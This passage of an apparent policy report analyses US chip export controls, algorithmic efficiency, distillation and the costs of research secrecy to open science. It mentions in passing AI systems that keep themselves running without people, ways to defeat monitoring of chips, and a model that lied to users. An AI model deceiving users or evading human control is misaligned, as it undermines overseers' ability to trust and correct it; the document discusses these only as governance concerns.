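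Chinese developers appear to depend heavily on rented chips. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to them. It would then take about six months longer to replace its best model.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek to the new rule and to defenses against distillation. But the rule had been in force for only a week when the article appeared, and existing providers still had most of their 90 days left. If the rule had already caused delays, the companies were probably reacting to the prospect of losing access. Models released during 2027 should give better evidence of its effect.

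The American government has also weakened its own controls. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. It never enforced the control on model weights in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and the November 2026 rule formally removed that control.

Controls on computing hardware have been a barrier for Chinese companies, though far from an absolute one. The companies have built very good models under the controls, so the controls have not kept them far from the frontier. But they have also smuggled chips, designed their models to work with weaker chips and rented better chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if the controls did not hinder them.

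### Do policymakers rely too much on chips?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policymakers wrongly equate computing power with danger. Limits on the largest computing clusters do nothing to restrict small military models. Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of weights, which run on small computers about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. Chinese researchers have built a dataset for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

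Gupta and Reddie also think the controls are politically fragile because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. When officials reconsidered the limits, they argued about sales and diplomacy rather than about whether particular weapons had become less dangerous. Gupta and Reddie would instead use regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do, taking account of data and algorithms as well as compute.

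They are right that chip controls miss many military uses of AI. Sastry and colleagues accept this and recommend other measures for specialized systems that need little computing power. But a small model that recognizes ships can't do AI research or write sophisticated attacks on software, so these examples don't show that computing power is unimportant for the most capable general-purpose models. A government could also use better tests to identify dangerous models and still have no way to stop a rival from building them.

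A different criticism concerns the use of compute to decide which models to regulate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many proposed thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were clearly among the best available, because the thresholds measured the main training run and developers had improved these models afterward. Ball prefers to regulate frontier companies rather than individual models. This objection is stronger against rules triggered by the size of a training run than against limits on chip sales, since companies also need chips to train and run reasoning models.

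The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the aim of the controls also shifted from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to addressing concerns about China in particular. A policy aimed at one country may do little about a criminal group elsewhere. It also gives that country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the supply chain less concentrated.

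Even some supporters of chip controls expect them to be temporary. Just Security cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who has argued that technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint but that controls can give governments time to write better rules.

### How better methods weaken chip controls

Suppose a government wants to keep others from building a model that takes 10,000 chips to train in a given time. If methods become g times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

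N = 10,000 / g^t

If efficiency continues to triple each year, as it has by historical estimate, the same task will need about 370 chips after three years. At the 2025 price of H100s, the chips would cost less than $12 million, down from about $310 million. Newer chips would reduce the cost further. A limit that once restrained everyone except large companies would then have to cover many universities and small businesses.

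| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2,960 | 5.7 years |
| 3× | 370 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10 | 1 year |

If secrecy or limits on research reduced yearly gains from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take more than three years longer before a cluster of 1,000 chips could do the job. At about that size, MIRI's researchers become unsure that intelligence agencies could find a cluster.

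This calculation treats effective compute as a single number. *GATE* (2025), a paper modeling the economic effects of AI automation, warns that progress in methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it makes new ones possible. If so, a chip limit meant to stop others from copying an older model would weaken faster than one meant to preserve a lead at the frontier. The threefold estimate also comes mostly from progress in training runs that were growing rapidly, and small developers may have gained less.

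### Does a shortage of chips slow the discovery of methods?

Chip controls would lose effectiveness more slowly if researchers needed large clusters to discover better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether they do by listing 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the computing power that researchers used in the paper introducing each one.

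About half the innovations would have been possible with no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Google's researchers developed the transformer on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some took a lot of hardware to test. Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods in rival countries.

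Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reached a result that seems to contradict this. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained small language models and measured how much computing power different designs needed to reach the same performance. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much as a modern transformer at one modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a higher level. They extended the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that even an early transformer was about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM.

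One study attributes 88% of the gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help large training runs much more than small ones. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of total gains, partly because they estimated a single sevenfold advantage for it instead of one that grows with scale.

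The MIT estimate is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights, so a small error in the trend would make a big difference at the scale of a commercial model. Gundlach and colleagues also say they might have found better settings for the LSTMs with a more thorough search.

Barnett studied how much computing power researchers used when they introduced a method, while Gundlach and colleagues studied how much a developer has to use to get most of the method's benefit. A university can invent a method as important as the transformer using only a few chips, but a company with thousands of chips will gain far more from it.

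Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so they don't show how much computing power it took to find the 36 successful ideas on his list. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important method may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters might abandon it.

A shortage of chips therefore probably does little to stop researchers from having good ideas, but makes it harder to recognize and use them. The company in the earlier example, with twenty promising tricks, needed about five months to find the one that worked because it had enough chips for only two large tests a month. With ten times as many chips, it could test all twenty in a month. If a larger company published which trick had worked, the smaller one would hardly need to search. The results of large experiments may therefore be the most valuable thing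 for a company with many chips to keep secret from a rival with few.

Hardware may become more important for developing new methods. In Barnett's data, the capacity of the hardware researchers used for this work roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to use them more carefully, so past researchers may have used more than they needed. Both studies also leave out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

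The MIT experiments also suggest that a collection of small secrets may be worth less than it seems. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements gives a predicted increase in training efficiency of about 22 times, but the actual increase was about eightfold because some of the improvements overlapped.

### How the barriers affect one another

Chips and methods can partly replace each other. Suppose a rival has a tenth as many chips as the leading company and its methods are a third as efficient, giving it a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute. Tripling its chips would raise that to a tenth, and so would obtaining the leader's methods. If a government lets the rival buy that many chips, it cancels out the benefit of keeping the methods secret. A government that spends heavily on protecting secrets while approving large chip sales is therefore undermining its own efforts.

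Chip controls also make distillation more valuable, because training on a stronger model's answers saves a developer computing power it would otherwise spend on trial and error. If this training raised a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in ten, the model would need about seven attempts instead of 700 for an even chance of solving it. A company with plenty of chips might manage 700 attempts, but one with few chips badly needs the answers. American companies' defenses against distillation and the new limits on rented chips should therefore have more effect together than either would alone. This also makes it hard to tell which one caused a particular delay.

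Restrictions can also undermine each other. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to invent methods that need fewer chips. If they publish those methods, as DeepSeek did, chip controls become less effective against everyone. Strict nationality rules could also weaken chip controls by sending experienced researchers to a rival that needs help getting more out of its chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a combination that avoids some of these conflicts. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make AI companies build in safeguards against misuse. But they would make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate. This fits the comparison above, since chips are the easiest input to control and broad rules on people can drive away talent. These measures would do less against a rival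 state that already had chips and good researchers. To deter such a state, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat that countries would sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects.

### When would governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (June 2026) describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

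| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in methods; new approaches that make limits on training less useful; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI systems that can keep themselves running without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training methods that use many small clusters; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
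| Reversible | Ways to defeat monitoring of chips; AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |

Many of these developments make others worse. If governments lose track of a large number of chips, for example, every improvement in methods lets the owners of those chips do more undetected. Training across many small clusters would have a similar effect, because each cluster could be below the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic from such training, though a skilled violator might disguise it.

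Barnett considers the creation of a dangerous model a turning point because using a model takes far less hardware than training it. A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run a copy. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how a developer could prove to another country that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch much smaller clusters, so Barnett thinks they should act before anyone trains one.

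He can't say exactly when it would be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell before training whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to act early. A skeptic could reply that it is also a reason to doubt the danger, and that governments would be accepting definite drawbacks to prevent something that may not happen.

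His ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they concern a strict international regime that could stop dangerous training anywhere. Even after many of these developments, a government could still impose less strict rules, such as requiring companies to report their tests or pay for harm they cause.

For now, Barnett recommends preparing for restrictions rather than halting AI. Governments would require new chips to report their location, fund research into monitoring what chips are doing, and allow exports of chip-making machines only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Companies would have to report their models' abilities and chip stocks to the government.

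He would also discourage sales of chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centers instead. This is compatible with the American limits on renting to Chinese companies, because a data center can stop serving a customer when the rules change. The November rule could give foreign data centers 90 days to get a license for their Chinese customers, but a deadline like that would have no effect on someone who already has a large stock of smuggled chips.

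## What do these measures cost open science?

Limits on chip sales make research more expensive, but scientists can still publish whatever they find. Most of the other measures restrict what researchers may say, whom they may work with or which data they may use, so they damage open science more directly.

Open science lets outsiders check results. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for how big a language model should be for a given amount of computing power. DeepMind showed in 2022 that the rule made models too big. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers read the data points off one of DeepMind's charts and found an error in one of DeepMind's three estimates. They could not have done this if DeepMind had kept its work private.

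Openness also lets people build on one another's work, as they did with Google's transformer. Students learn by repeating published work, as the two master's students at Brown did when they rebuilt GPT-2. Publication lets outsiders test what powerful companies say about their products.

| Measure | Main damage | What it leaves mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | Outsiders can't check results or test the company's claims | University research |
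| Publication bans | Checking, building, teaching and scrutiny all suffer in the banned area | Subjects clearly outside the ban |
| Nationality and visa rules | Students and foreign colleagues lose places in good laboratories | Access to published results |
| Employment contracts | Ideas move less between employers, and staff may be afraid to report dangers | Published work |
| Data controls | Fewer people can repeat or extend studies that use the data | Work with other data |
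| Chip controls | Researchers in some countries can't repeat large experiments | Freedom to publish |

These measures also harm the governments and companies that impose them. Wartime secrecy orders led American inventors to leave the restricted fields, and the China Initiative was followed by more departures of experienced scientists. Companies that restrict information to separate teams slow their own research.

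### How closed is the field already?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above 37 in 2023.

The index exaggerates the fall. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added new questions and raised the standard for several old ones. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

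But some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Of the 100 items, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. A company could keep all of these secret and still score 66 by disclosing the rest, such as its safety tests, its rules for users and the effects of its products. A few of the remaining items, such as a model's size and design, might help a rival, but most would not. Much of the current secrecy therefore does little to keep methods from spreading. IBM scored 95, but it doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

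Code for training models has also become scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. Companies built 87 of the 2025 models by themselves, and universities built one.

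The evidence from companies' research papers is more mixed. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, but that these papers explain their experiments more fully than academic papers do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a broad fall in published research between 2023 and 2024, especially steep at Google DeepMind. Corporate papers on generative AI had been cited an average of 78 times each, far more than academic ones, so losing them matters more than losing the same number of academic papers.

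Many AI companies never published much in the first place. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, examined 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper, 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. Together, the 317 companies produced about one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight of them had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many of these companies use to announce their work.

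AI companies keep quiet about their research partly because openness earns them little. A drug company can publish a discovery and still charge for it, because a patent protects it. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, says nobody has paid Google for it.

University researchers would struggle even if companies published everything. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Most universities can't afford to repeat such training runs. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers at poorer universities often have to use free or outdated models.

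Open research is still growing outside the leading companies. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI publications rose again in 2025, and that uploads to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, had tripled since 2023. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models. One of them matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 has almost 90 times as many weights.

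A government secrecy rule would change little at OpenAI, which already keeps its training methods secret. It would do most of its damage at universities, nonprofits like the Allen Institute, and companies like DeepSeek that still publish their training methods. These are also the main places where a student without a job at a leading company can learn to train a model.

### What secrecy costs safety

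Secrecy can hide a dangerous model as well as the method for building it. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary, argues that dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and weapon design appear first in such internal models, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see them. A model that can do AI research may also be worth more to a company as a private tool than as a product, since rivals could buy the product. Companies would then have a reason never to release their most important models.

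The commentary calls for companies to tell the government about their strongest internal models and to guard those models better against theft. It doesn't call for them to publish their methods. Companies can be accountable to officials and still keep secrets from rivals, although the public has to trust the officials.

Secrecy can also keep safety methods from the developers who need them. In the earlier illustration, each developer has an independent 2% chance of a fatal error each year. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes such an error in a given year is about 9.6%. A technique that halves each user's risk would lower that chance only to 8.7% if the company that discovered it kept it secret, but to 4.9% if all five developers used it.

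Computer security specialists have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they say that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of safety, and that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. One of their examples is the "anonymous" user data that Netflix, AOL and others put online after removing the names. Experts had already voiced doubts, but organizations took the danger seriously only after researchers publicly identified people in such data.

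Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support this view with a mathematical model. In it, honest hackers report the flaws they find, criminals exploit them, and each hacker chooses which system to examine. If n hackers examine the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + … + w(s_n))

where s is a hacker's skill and w is a function that rises with skill. A secret system costs more to examine than an open one. Criminals usually gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to pay.

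If a flaw is worth $100,000 to a criminal and $10,000 to an honest hacker, and examining a secret system costs $20,000, only criminals will look. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, a criminal is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a secret system than in an open one. Their proof assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free, and that the flaws honest hackers report will be fixed.

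Some people in the field accept a degree of secrecy. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that obscurity can sometimes help defend a particular system, and notes that many administrators add unusual protections to open-source software.

The argument for openness is strong for a model's safeguards, because the company can often repair them when outsiders find a way around them. Yet Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many leading AI products forbid or discourage outsiders from testing safeguards this way. The argument is much weaker for training methods. A company that hides a cheaper way to train models is keeping others from building a system, rather than protecting its own from attack, and no repair would undo the effects of publishing the method. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that fears of human extinction from the spread of AI have no counterpart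 in computer security.

Secrecy also gives more power to the few people who know the secrets. While the NSA and the AI companies kept the encryption findings of 2026 to themselves, a small group of officials and executives decided what everyone else would learn, and outsiders could not judge whether they decided well. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary promises and recent laws increasingly let companies disclose information privately, and that private disclosure can't create public trust by itself. AI News quotes Stanford's finding that companies rarely report safety tests on a common set of benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare most models even when the results are published.

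### Could the limits be narrow?

Supporters of limits reply that most scientists would never notice them. An astronomer who uses AI to classify galaxies doesn't need a secret method for training models at a third of the usual cost. The proposal to control data about dangerous pathogens would restrict only about 1% of biological data. Some people also think less progress in AI would be a benefit. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told reporters that AI research could speed up the development of models that threaten society, whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

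A narrowly written rule can still block a lot of harmless research. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 AI papers a year, of which 200 are dangerous. If they stop 90% of the dangerous papers and mistakenly stop 2% of the others, they will hold back 180 dangerous papers and almost 2,000 harmless ones. Cautious researchers would also avoid subjects close to the restricted ones.

The best test of a narrow limit came from a dispute over bird flu research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

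In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The board had no power to enforce this. The journals agreed to wait, but wanted a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them to watch for dangerous strains. Neither the US government nor participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found a practical way to do this. The participants favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

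The American board looked at revised versions of both papers in March and changed its mind. It approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also made Fouchier get an export license before he sent his revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. Nature published Kawaoka's work in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The details therefore stayed out of the journals for about four and a half months for one paper and six for the other. Conditions for withholding them were nearly ideal, since there were only two papers, both teams had American government funding, and the danger was easy to explain. Even so, Fouchier had already described his result at a conference, and a board, two journals and several governments all had a say, with none clearly in charge.

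The restrictions on research lasted longer than those on publication. In January 2012, flu scientists agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding a wider group of experiments on flu and two other viruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017.

A later case went more smoothly. In 2013 public-health scientists in California described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. The sequence became public after government scientists found that an existing antitoxin did work. It was clear from the start that an effective antitoxin would end the secrecy. A new way to train AI models has no equivalent remedy, so someone would have to choose another condition for releasing it.

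### Ways to reduce the damage

The flu dispute might have gone better if officials had already had a way to share details with approved scientists. AI companies now offer approved researchers some access to their models. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programs, several of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, that give academics access to AI models or computing power. One of Anthropic's programs verifies life scientists.

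Programs that let researchers question a model don't reveal how the company trained it. The company also decides who gets access, so researchers who depend on that access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, report how many applicants it refuses, and give smaller universities a fairer chance.

Another compromise is to delay publication. Hall and colleagues describe how security researchers normally report a flaw to the developer in private, wait for a repair and then publish. Researchers can still get credit for work they publish late. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent Physical Review a letter about element 94, later named plutonium, but withheld it from publication until the war was over. The journal printed it in 1946 with the original date, and Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

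Short publication delays do much less harm to students than long ones. Six months is a small part of a PhD, but a student whose thesis stays secret for three years may have nothing to show an employer. Each delay should therefore have a fixed end date, which reviewers can extend only for a good reason, and should end early if someone else publishes the same method. Officials may still extend delays out of habit, as they do with most secrecy orders on patents.

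Companies could also publish their safety research and withhold the methods that make models more capable. This works for many results. A company can report that its model lied to users, and how it found out, without revealing how it trained the model. But the same discovery often helps with both safety and capability. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments about which of two attempts was better. They were working on a safety problem, how to get AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT.

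Other safety tools can be misused. A filter that helps developers remove dangerous biological information from training data could also help someone collect it. If a company shows a model's full reasoning, outsiders can look for signs of deception, but rivals can use the same text for distillation.

Outsiders may also need to know how a model works to judge whether it is safe. Hall and colleagues point out that the training data and the score the model is trained to improve are essential parts of an AI system, so nobody can fully analyze the system without them. But publishing the score may make it easier to game, and they know of no good parallel for this problem in computer security. Judging each finding separately is therefore better than labeling whole projects as "safety" or "capability" work. A company could publish a model's failure and the test that revealed it, and ask reviewers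 about any details that would also help someone build a stronger model.

Independent reviewers could check what remains secret. AI Frontiers suggests that CAISI, which already tests some models before release, should test them earlier in development. Reviewers would promise to protect the methods but publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the company. Companies that hire outside security auditors often commit in advance to releasing the report, and an AI company could do the same. The flu board could only give advice. Reviewers would limit needless secrecy more effectively if they could order a company or agency to release what it had no good reason to hide.

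Reviewers might also leak, but the added risk is small. In the earlier example, secrets known to 100 insiders lasted 8 months on average, and they ended more often because outsiders found the method themselves than because insiders leaked it. Telling ten reviewers, each as likely to leak as an insider, would raise the total rate at which such secrets end from 1.5 to 1.55 a year, shortening the average by about eight days.
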